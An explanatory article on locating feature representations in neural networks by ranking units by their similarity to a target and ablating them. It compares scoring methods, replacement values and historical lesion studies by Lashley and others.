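# Locating a representation in a neural network by ablating the units most similar to it

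## The question and the reasoning behind the test

A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts using examples. No programmer writes out the rules, so nobody can look up which part of the network does what. One way to find out is to ablate the units most similar to a target representation. A researcher picks the units whose responses most closely match some feature, switches them off, and measures what the network can no longer do.

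A hypothetical network sorts photographs by what they show and labels a picture of a robin "bird". Somewhere between the pixels and the label, it has separated birds from everything else. A dozen components might do nearly all of this, or several thousand might each contribute a little while also helping to identify cats and bicycles. Researchers can observe which components are active whenever a photograph shows a bird, but activity alone doesn't show that a component helps produce the label. To test that, they have to interfere with the component. The same question arises for a language, a person or a city in a model that produces text.

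### Units, layers and probes

A network calculates in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes another list to the next. A unit is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. To compute an activation, the network typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change from one photograph to the next.

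In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a unit is a channel, which detects one pattern at every position in the image. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that early units respond to edges, middle units to textures, and last-layer units to whole objects, though some middle units respond to nothing a person could meaningfully describe. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has eight layers and 60 million parameters. Its designers gave the last layer one unit for each label, so finding a "bird" unit there is no discovery, and the search concerns the earlier layers.

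Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the model's components as reading from this stream and writing their results back into it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately, and their neurons are the units that researchers most often ablate. Since every component adds to the stream, switching off one neuron removes only that neuron's contribution, and later layers can still read what the others have written.

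A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. Suppose she has two thousand photographs, half of them with birds. She runs them through the network, records the list of activations $a$ in one layer for each photograph, and fits a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

comes out near 1 for birds and near 0 for the rest. Here $w \cdot a$ is a weighted sum of the activations, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. She then scores the probe on photographs that played no part in the fitting, the arrangement that *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out formally. Without that separation a probe could do well by memorising its examples. The vector $w$ is also one candidate for the target direction, the line through activation space along which photographs go from "no bird" to "bird". None of this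 touches the network, whose own weights stay as they were.

### The inference in premises

The test rests on a short argument:

1. The selected units match the target: they respond to it more closely than other units do.
2. Ablating the selected units harms the target task.
3. Ablating comparable units does not harm it, or harms it far less.

Therefore the network uses the selected units for the target.

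The researcher tests the first premise by ranking the units. She gives each unit a similarity score, which can be any measure of how well it matches the target, and selects the units with the highest scores. She tests the second premise by replacing each selected unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current photograph, such as zero or the unit's average, and counting how many birds the network then gets wrong. To test the third, she repeats the removal on neighbours, which come next in the ranking or are close by some other measure, and on matched controls, which are an equal number of unselected units from the same layer.

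The third premise is included because an ablation may worsen a network's answers simply by pushing its activations into a state that never occurred in training. Millière and Buckner require any such experiment to rule out this explanation of its result.

All three premises are also consistent with a rival explanation, that the selected units matter for everything the network does. For example, a few units might track the overall contrast of the picture, and the bird photographs might happen to be high in contrast. These units would score well, and removing them would ruin bird recognition while removing other units would not. But removing them would also impair recognition of cats and bicycles. The researcher therefore also has to measure this off-target damage. Her case is stronger if removing the "cat" units impairs cat recognition but spares bird recognition, since the two results together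 form what psychologists call a double dissociation.

If removing the selected units does no harm, the network may still use them, because other units could carry the same information. If removal does cause harm, the conclusion is also limited. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that ablation acts on a network that was trained with the unit present. Ablation can therefore show that this network relies on its bird units, but not that a network has to develop bird units to recognise birds. Testing that requires training another network under pressure not to form them.

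### Readable, used and stored

Three claims about a unit are easy to confuse: that one can read some information from it, that the network uses that information, and that the information is stored there.

A successful probe is evidence only that a network carries a piece of information, not that the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with an old philosophical notion of carrying information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. Many things carry information that nothing uses. Millière and Buckner imagine somebody throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but it would be silly to conclude that the pond represents the word.

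Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, make the same distinction between readable and used information, with an example from the brain. An experimenter can decode whether a person is looking at a house or a chair from the activity of face-selective neurons, yet those neurons may contribute nothing to recognising houses and chairs. They then tried something close to the test described here. They fitted two statistical models that predicted the response of a face-selective region in one person's brain from the activations of a single AlexNet layer. Both predicted new responses about equally well. For each model, they ablated the 1% of units with the most weight and recorded the loss of accuracy on each of 1,000 image categories. The two patterns of loss had a correlation of only 0.149. This result comes from one brain region in one subject, but it is a problem for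 the first premise because it shows that two reasonable ways of choosing the units that match a target can lead to quite different damage.

The test is evidence about whether the network uses a unit to recognize birds, not about where it stores what it has learned about them. That knowledge lies in the weights, and a bird unit's activation for one photograph depends on weights in every earlier layer. A unit that only passes on a result from those layers could satisfy all three premises, because ablating it would block the result. Ablating activations also leaves every weight in place, so recognition returns as soon as the researcher lifts the ablation.

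Millière and Buckner give three criteria, taken from a 2023 paper by Harding, for calling a pattern of activation a representation of a feature. The pattern should carry information about the feature, it should influence the model's behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and the model should be capable of misrepresenting the feature. Probing can provide evidence for the first criterion, and ablation for the second. An example of misrepresentation would be a kite against the sky activating the bird pattern, so that the network treats the kite as a bird and mislabels it. Removing the pattern cannot show that the network can make this kind of error, but inducing the pattern where there is no bird might.

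Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion, misrepresentation, belongs on the list. Harding includes it because, if representation explains success, misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, and so leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for identifying beliefs. The disagreement matters little for ablation, because all three accounts keep some version of the first two criteria, which are the ones ablation can test.

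### Lashley and the memory trace

Brain researchers used this reasoning long before artificial neural networks existed. Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904 for the physical trace that a memory leaves in the nervous system (Josselyn, Köhler and Frankland, 2017, *Heroes of the Engram*). Two years earlier, according to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, the psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz taught cats to escape from a puzzle box and then removed parts of their cortex. Cats with frontal damage lost the skill, while cats with damage elsewhere kept it. But some of the cats with frontal damage relearned it so easily that Franz began to doubt strict localisation.

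Karl Lashley learned the surgery from Franz and took the programme much further, using rats and mazes. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) quotes the procedure of one experiment from 1929. Lashley trained each rat until it made ten faultless runs in a row, waited ten days, and retrained it to the same standard to measure ordinary forgetting. He then operated, waited another ten days, and retrained the rat again for up to 150 trials. No rat that had lost less than 10% of its cortex showed a significant loss of the habit, wherever the injury was, and serious impairment was rare when the loss was below 15%.

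Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, summed up such results by saying that the more cortex an animal lost, the more it forgot, which he called mass action. He also said that, over a wide range, the location of the loss made no difference. He called this equipotentiality, meaning that any intact part could do the work of a lost part. By 1950 he was joking that the evidence seemed to rule out learning altogether, although it did sometimes occur (quoted in Thompson, *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*).

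The size of an injury mattered, and its place probably did too. When Thomas regrouped the 1929 rats by where their injuries were, five animals that had lost only 9.7 to 11.0% of the cortex, all of it in the parieto-occipital region towards the back, made significantly more errors after surgery. Among rats with slightly larger injuries, those with damage in that region got worse, while those with little or none there showed no significant change. The latter group had only four rats, so its result is weak evidence, and another five rats with very small parieto-occipital injuries showed no deficit. Lashley did not deny localisation in general. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) gives his mature conclusion as memories being distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex, which is a much weaker claim than that memories are everywhere.

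Lashley saw two possible explanations for his result. The cells specialised for a habit might be scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells. His method could not decide between them, because a lesion removes whatever lies in one patch, and if the relevant cells are scattered evenly, every patch of a given size holds about the same share. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher has to select cells by what they respond to, wherever they are, and remove those. Memory researchers have since moved in that direction. *The Emergent Engram* describes claims to have captured the cells that were active while an animal learned. The experiment is easy in an artificial network because, as Barrett and colleagues note, the researcher can record every unit's response to any input and ablate exactly the units she wants.

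A rat can find its way through a maze by touch, smell, hearing and sight, and W. W. Norton reports the suggestion that the association with each sense may have its own small location. A small injury would then remove one cue and leave the rest, so the habit as a whole would look spread out even though every part of it was local. A bird classifier may similarly have some units for beaks, some for feathers and some for branches and sky. If so, the choice of representation matters as much as the choice of units to ablate, because "beak" could be localised even if "bird" is not.

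### Localised and distributed encoding

Encoding is localised when a small set of units carries the target, so that removing those units destroys the network's use of the target but spares its other functions. The units need not be adjacent, so Lashley's scattered cells would count if there were few of them and they did little else. The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight or thought of one's grandmother. Millière and Buckner report that neuroscientists have largely given up this model.

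Encoding is distributed when many units each contribute a little to representing the target, and usually serve other features as well. One unit might respond to birds, the colour red and the texture of gravel. This overlap is useful because it lets a network represent more features than it has units, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. When encoding is distributed, removing a few units weakens many abilities slightly without eliminating any. Early network researchers saw this gradual decline when they disabled units at random, and called it graceful degradation.

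Many cases fall between the two, and neither definition specifies how few units count as a small set. Redundancy can also make an encoding look distributed when a single unit would be enough. If twenty units each carry the whole of "bird", for example, removing any one of them changes nothing.

Leavitt and Morcos drew testable predictions from the contrast. If the network depends on selective single units, ablating a unit should reduce accuracy on images that contain its feature, and the drop should be proportional to the unit's selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to that feature than to other things. If the network depends more on patterns across units, removing a direction that mixes many units should reduce accuracy more than removing single units does.

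## Ranking units by their similarity to the target

To find a network's bird units, a researcher first has to define "bird" in a form she can compare with a unit. She can use labelled photographs, some with birds and some without, and measure how strongly each unit responds to them. Or she can use a target direction and compare it with each unit's weights. Both the definition and the formula for the similarity score affect the ranking, sometimes enough to reverse it.

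### Defining the target

The photographs without birds are the contrast set, and a poor choice of them can distort the ranking. If most of the bird photographs show sky and the contrast photographs show kitchens, units that respond to sky will rank high. A matched contrast set resembles the target set in everything except the feature under study. Matching is easier with text. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares a language model's activations on grammatical sentences with those on ungrammatical counterparts, one grammatical phenomenon at a time, so a unit that responds only to a sentence's topic should not rank high.

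A looser contrast allows other explanations. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a "language network" inside language models by selecting the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. But sentences differ from non-words in grammar, meaning and the familiarity of their words, and the selected neurons might respond to any of these. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) adds that the method may have just picked outlier neurons, in which case the damage from removing them would not be evidence of a language network.

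A target direction summarizes the same examples in one vector. The simplest is the difference of means, which is the layer's mean activation over the bird photographs minus its mean activation over the contrast set.

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{target}} - \bar{a}_{\text{contrast}}$$

Whatever the two sets share cancels out. The weights of a linear probe usually give a somewhat different direction. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) use no contrast set. They average the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, across 2,000 hateful comments from Wikipedia. Since they subtract nothing, their "concept vector" for hate also contains whatever Wikipedia comments have in common.

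### Scores from a unit's responses

With labelled inputs, the researcher can score each unit from its activations alone. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a class selectivity index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit that averages 4 on birds and 1 on everything else scores 0.6.

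The index is easy to read and allows comparison between units of very different scale. But because it ignores scale, a unit that averages 0.04 on birds and 0.01 elsewhere also scores 0.6, though its activations may be too small to matter. The index also measures selectivity only for the class that activates a unit most, so a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, as Morcos and colleagues point out. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which does count that information.

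A difference of means can also serve as the score for a single unit, and *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes a ranking method, Probeless, that works this way. The difference ignores how much the unit's activations vary. Welch's t-statistic corrects for that:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

where $m$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, the standard deviation and the number of inputs in the target set (1) and the contrast set (0). Suppose two units both rise by 0.5 on bird photographs, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 0.1. With 100 photographs in each set, their t-statistics are about 1.2 and 35. The second unit is a far more reliable sign of a bird.

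*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applies this statistic to the absolute values of the activations at each sentence's last token and selects the top 1% of units in the residual stream. Taking absolute values counts strongly negative activations as strong responses, but it would hide a unit whose activation was +3 for every grammatical sentence and −3 for every ungrammatical one, since both become 3. The 1% cut-off is a convention, so the study repeats its main results with 0.5% and 5%. Other scores measure how little a unit's activations on the two sets overlap.

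Correlation is the other standard choice. The researcher writes $c_i = 1$ if photograph $i$ contains the target and 0 if not, and computes

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over all $n$ photographs. Its advantage shows when the target is rare. Imagine 1,000 photographs, ten of which contain birds, and five of those ten are robins. One unit has activation 1 on the robins and 0 on everything else, while another has activation 1 on all ten birds. If the target is "robin", the difference of means gives the robin unit a score of 1 and the bird unit a score of 0.995, which is practically a tie. Their correlations with the label are 1 and 0.71.

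In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 such measures detect missing or false labels. They took neurons together with a concept that described them well, then either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or doubled the number of labels by adding false ones at random. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Correlation did so for more than 99% of neurons in each test, and cosine similarity and intersection over union also passed. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the unit is strongly active and the target is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. The difference of means fell for only 60% of neurons when labels were deleted. Most of the failures involved rare concepts.

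They start with a neuron and ask which description fits it, which is the reverse of the researcher's question. But they also took neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, scored every pairing of neuron and description, and measured how consistently the right pairs scored above the wrong ones. Correlation reached 0.88 and the difference of means 0.70, where 1 is perfect. That comparison also applies to ranking units, though hidden units are likely to be messier than units with a known function.

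The same study warns against the common shortcut of looking only at the inputs that excite a unit most. The robin unit's top photographs all contain birds, so someone who looked only at those would mistake it for a general bird unit, because they don't include the sparrows it missed.

Cosine similarity between a unit's activations and the labels is sensitive to the unit's average activation. For four photographs with labels (1, 1, 0, 0), a unit with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) has cosine similarity 1, but a unit with activations (11, 11, 10, 10) has 0.74, although it separates the photographs just as cleanly. Correlation is 1 for both units because it subtracts the means first. Oikarinen and colleagues give this sensitivity as a reason for caution about cosine similarity.

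### Probe weights

All these scores treat each unit alone, which is a problem if the target depends on several units in combination. The usual alternative, described in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), is to train a linear probe on the whole layer and rank units by the size of their probe weights. The probe can find a group of units that predict the target together even if each predicts it poorly alone.

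But a large weight doesn't always mark a unit that responds to the target. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of the presence of a bird and the glare in the photograph, and a second unit measures glare alone. The best probe for birds subtracts the second unit's activation from the first's, so both units get equally large weights, although the second doesn't respond to birds.

The ranking also depends on how the researcher trains the probe. Training normally includes a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most weights to zero, so a few units stand out. An L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, spreads the weight over units that carry the same information. If twenty units are exact copies of one another, an L2 probe gives each a twentieth of their total weight, so all twenty may drop down the ranking. Nothing in the L1 penalty favours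 one copy over another, so an L1 probe's choice of units can be unstable. Elastic net combines the two penalties, and Sajjad and colleagues say this helps it find both single specialised neurons and groups.

A probe's weights also depend on the scale of each unit's activations. A unit whose activations are ten times larger needs a weight ten times smaller to have the same effect on the probe. Variance differs greatly between layers, so the survey recommends rescaling every unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before fitting. It also recommends control tasks, in which the probe is trained on arbitrary labels. A probe that does well on those is memorising, and its weights are poor evidence about the network.

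### Units that read a direction and units that write it

The remaining scores use the network's weights. For an MLP neuron in a transformer, two sets of weights are relevant. In the simplest design, the neuron multiplies the residual stream $x$ by its input weights, applies a function $f$, and adds a multiple of its output weights back to the stream:

$$a = f(w_{in} \cdot x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,w_{out}$$

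The neuron reads the direction $w_{in}$, in the sense that its activation rises when the stream points that way, and it writes the direction $w_{out}$. The researcher can compare either one with the target direction $d$ using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w, d) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\|w\|\,\|d\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it.

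A neuron could read "Ireland" and write "Dublin", an example from *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025). If the target is "Ireland", ranking by input weights would find this neuron, but ablating it would leave "Ireland" in the residual stream and remove part of "Dublin". Ranking by output weights finds the neurons that write the target into the stream, so ablating them reduces the target itself. The right ranking depends on whether the researcher wants to know where the network uses the target or where it produces it.

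The sign of the cosine matters as well. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 language models. They call neurons that write roughly what they read enrichment neurons, and those that write roughly the opposite depletion neurons. Ablating a depletion neuron would normally leave more of the target in the stream. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote close to a direction they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. Most of these were a kind of enrichment neuron, while depletion neurons appeared mainly in the last layers. Ranking by the absolute value of the input cosine would mix the two kinds.

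The models in that study use a more complicated design, in which each neuron has two reading vectors:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for most negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Since the second factor can be negative, the same neuron may add its output direction in one context and subtract it in another. The two reading vectors are often nearly at right angles yet still seem to detect the same concept. This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that detects its concept very precisely can therefore get only a moderate score from either vector, and the paper warns against treating similarity of weights as similarity of meaning.

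### Why cosine and contribution can disagree

Cosine similarity doesn't account for the length of a neuron's output weights or the size of its activation, both of which affect how much the neuron adds to the target direction. Suppose three neurons write to a two-dimensional stream, and the target direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

| Neuron | Output weights | Cosine with target | Mean activation | Contribution along target | Contribution at right angles |
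|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | (3, 3) | 0.99 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| C | (4, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |

A neuron's contribution along the target is its mean activation times the dot product $w_{out} \cdot d$. For neuron C, this is 3 × (4 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 7.2. Ranking the neurons by cosine gives the order A, B, C, and ranking them by contribution reverses it.

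Clement Neo defended the dot product in an online discussion of a neuron's effect on a language model's choice between "a" and "an". Neo argued that a transformer scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that word's vector, so the dot product measures the neuron's effect on the score. Neo acknowledged that output weights alone leave out how strongly the rest of the network activates the neuron, and suggested scaling the neuron's score by the size of its input weights.

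The last column gives one reason to prefer the cosine. Neuron C adds more at right angles to the target than along it, so ablating it would disturb many things besides the target. Ablating A would disturb little else, but it would also barely affect the target. B is the best candidate in this example, though neither ranking puts it first.

Mean activation can also mislead. If neuron C has activation 3 on every input, its 7.2 is a constant that doesn't help the network tell birds from anything else. The researcher can guard against this by replacing the mean activation with the difference between the neuron's mean activations on the target and contrast sets.

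### Space and time neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used weight similarity to look for neurons that track geography and dates in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They assembled six sets of names: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City, and historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They ran each name through a model and saved the residual stream at its last token. Then they fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, by ridge regression:

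$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The rows of $A$ are the saved activations, $Y$ holds the true coordinates or dates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of an L2 penalty. On names held out from training, the probes for the largest model explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of world places and 84% in the dates of historical figures, but only 36% in the coordinates of places in New York. Nonlinear probes did little better, so a linear direction seems a fair way to define these targets.

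The probe may still have supplied some of the geography. If the model represented only which country a place was in, a probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probes. For the largest model, this raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right relative position but the wrong absolute one. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

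They then searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with the probe directions. When they projected the saved activations onto the weights of the best matches, the results tracked the true places and dates across every type of name. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates. For neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation with the release dates of artworks was 0.77.

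Two experiments tested whether such neurons affect the model's output. In the first, the authors gave the model prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and held neuron 3610 at a series of fixed values while recording the probabilities of the next digits. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer, which they describe as random. Changing neuron 3610 alone changed the predicted decade in all three cases, so the neuron can affect the model's answer. But holding a neuron at chosen values doesn't show how much the model relies on it in ordinary use.

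In the second experiment, an ablation, the authors set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the places in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's next-token loss rose most. For one space neuron, all ten of the worst cases concerned climate, and seven of those involved codes from the Köppen climate classification. The largest rise was 2.1, which means that the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of what it had been, assuming the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual. For the other space neuron, the correct token was "Europe" in five of the ten worst cases.

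The results for the time neurons were less clear. For neuron 3610, only two of the ten worst cases were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in song and album titles, and the largest rise was 1.1. A neuron that tracks release dates might well help narrow down a title. But the chosen articles were about places and contemporary art and entertainment, so the worst cases for almost any neuron would probably have included titles and place names. Because the paper lists no worst cases for comparison neurons, the ablation is much weaker evidence than the pinning experiment, which included a comparison.

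Gurnee and Tegmark treated a single neuron's accuracy as a lower bound on how well the model represents place or date, and the probe's accuracy as an approximate upper bound. They did not claim that these few neurons hold the model's map. They expected many features to overlap on the same neurons (superposition), and wrote that this generally makes single neurons the wrong level of analysis.

### Searching with a word

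In a language model, the researcher may not need examples at all. The model already has a vector for each token, its embedding, and that vector can serve as the target direction. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, took the embedding $e$ of a word such as "CEO" and selected the $k$ weight vectors most similar to it across all layers:

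$$Q(e) = \text{top-}k\,\{\cos(e, p)\}$$

where $p$ ranges over, for instance, the input weights of every MLP neuron. This needs no forward pass, the run of an input through the network, so it is cheap even for very large models and cannot depend on a bad choice of examples.

They then zeroed the selected weight vectors, which is nearly the same as ablating the neurons, and asked the model to name the chief executives of large companies. Questions about national capitals served as the control task, and an equal number of randomly chosen units as the control ablation. With 2% of the units removed, the accuracies were:

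| Model | CEOs, selected units removed | CEOs, random units removed | Capitals, selected units removed | Capitals, random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 7% | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 14% | 76% | 71% | 96% |
| Bloom-176B | 15% | 87% | 99% | 100% |

For OPT-6.7B and Bloom-176B, this is close to the pattern the test is designed to detect. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the selected units were also important for capitals, so the damage was much less specific. Results also varied with the task, and the paper suggests that the method depends on how specific the query word is. "CEO" has one main meaning, but many features have no single word that stands for them.

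The method assumes that weights throughout the network use the same directions as the embeddings. The mathematics behind this assumption leaves out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step. If a middle layer represents chief executives along a different direction, the search will miss the units that use it. In OPT-6.7B, the selected units were most common in the first and last layers, where one would expect the closest match with the embeddings, but they also peaked between layers 5 and 10. A successful ablation therefore shows that the search found some of the units that matter, but not how many it missed.

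### Dimensions that dominate similarity

Cosine similarity also assumes that the coordinates of the activation space are of roughly comparable size. In many language models they aren't. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in four models of the time: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They split the cosine between two activation vectors into one term for each coordinate:

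$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two of XLNet's layers, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the total. In its final layer, the leading coordinate had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

For example, the vectors (100, 1, −1) and (100, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, but without the first coordinate they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar effect in real models. After they removed a single coordinate from the final layer of XLNet, the new similarities between tokens explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones.

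The large weight of those coordinates in the cosine would have been justified if they had also controlled the models' predictions. To test this, the researchers set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's predicted word probabilities with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and the dominant coordinates often did have more effect than an average one, but their influence on similarity was a poor guide to their influence on behaviour. The dominant coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

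This study compared activations with each other, but the same problem can affect a ranking by weights, which compares units with a target direction. A plain average of activations, like the concept vector of Kavuri and colleagues, may point largely along whichever coordinates are biggest, and the units that best match it will then be the ones that write to those coordinates. Subtracting a contrast mean removes any constant offset, but it doesn't help where a coordinate also varies a lot, as in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel had the most success with standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between words then agreed better with human judgements in nearly every layer.

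Another response is to give up similarity and rank units by their effect. Kavuri and colleagues use their concept vector only as an input. They feed it to the model, switch off each MLP neuron in turn, and add up the changes in the log-probabilities of a list $T$ of words that stand for the concept:

$$E_j = \sum_{t \in T} \left|\log p_{\text{without } j}(t) - \log p(t)\right|$$

The neurons with the highest $E_j$ are their concept neurons. The calculation goes straight from a neuron's layer to the output, so it omits the neuron's effects through later layers. Taking the absolute value also groups neurons that promote the words with neurons that suppress them. Ranking by effect weakens the ablation test that follows. If a researcher selects units because removing them changes the model's predictions, she learns nothing new by finding that their removal changes the predictions, unless she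 measures the damage on new inputs and a different task.

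## Removing the units and comparing them with their neighbours

After ranking the units, the researcher has to choose what to replace their activations with, how many units to remove, at which tokens to remove them, and how to measure the damage. Any of these choices can change the outcome. In one language model, setting 188 neurons to zero barely affected its predictions of English text, while setting the same neurons to a different constant did more than a hundred times as much damage.

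### Replacement values

Zero is the simplest replacement. It suits a unit that stays at zero unless its pattern is present, because ablation then sets the unit to the value it would have if the pattern were absent. But many units have no such default value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component.

Suppose a unit has activation 11 on birds and 10 on everything else. A bicycle unit in the next layer has activation $\max(0, v + 10 - a)$, where $a$ is the first unit's activation and $v$ is the evidence for wheels, which runs from 0 to 3. The bicycle unit normally never exceeds 3. If the researcher sets $a$ to zero, the bicycle unit rises to at least 10 on every photograph, a level that never occurred in training, and the network may start labelling everything a bicycle. Setting $a$ to 10.5 also removes the difference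 between birds and other things, but changes the bicycle unit's activation by at most 0.5.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of something false, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never met in training. Any replacement that is independent of the input deletes everything the component carried. So if two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the extra damage must be spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least harm:

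$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The value $a^*$ is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using a value from another input. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation. The argument also applies to single neurons, but the percentages may not, because the components tested were attention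 heads and whole MLP blocks.

Using the mean avoids the worst of this, but the effect depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across those inputs. If she averages a bird unit's activation over bird photographs alone, she replaces it with a typical response to a bird, so the ablation doesn't remove the information that a bird is present. To remove it, she needs to include other photographs in the average.

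Resampling replaces the activation with the unit's value on another input, drawn at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled option, since every replacement is a value that actually occurs, and notes that it measures something different from replacing the activation with the mean. For example, a unit might be 0 on half the photographs and 8 on the rest, and a later unit might respond only when the first is above 5. If the first unit is set to its mean, 4, the later unit never responds. Resampling makes it respond on a random half of the photographs, so the measured damage is an average over two different failures. The drawn value may also conflict with the information other units carry about the photograph, which is one reason resampling did more damage than the best constant in Li and Janson's experiment.

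Units that are usually inactive need further care. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three ways of resampling the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly zeros. The first draws from all of a feature's values, including zeros, so it can activate a feature where it was inactive. The second leaves zeros alone and replaces positive values only with other positive values. The third also requires the new value to come from a similar position in the text. The last two keep the activations more realistic, but they preserve the information about whether the feature was active.

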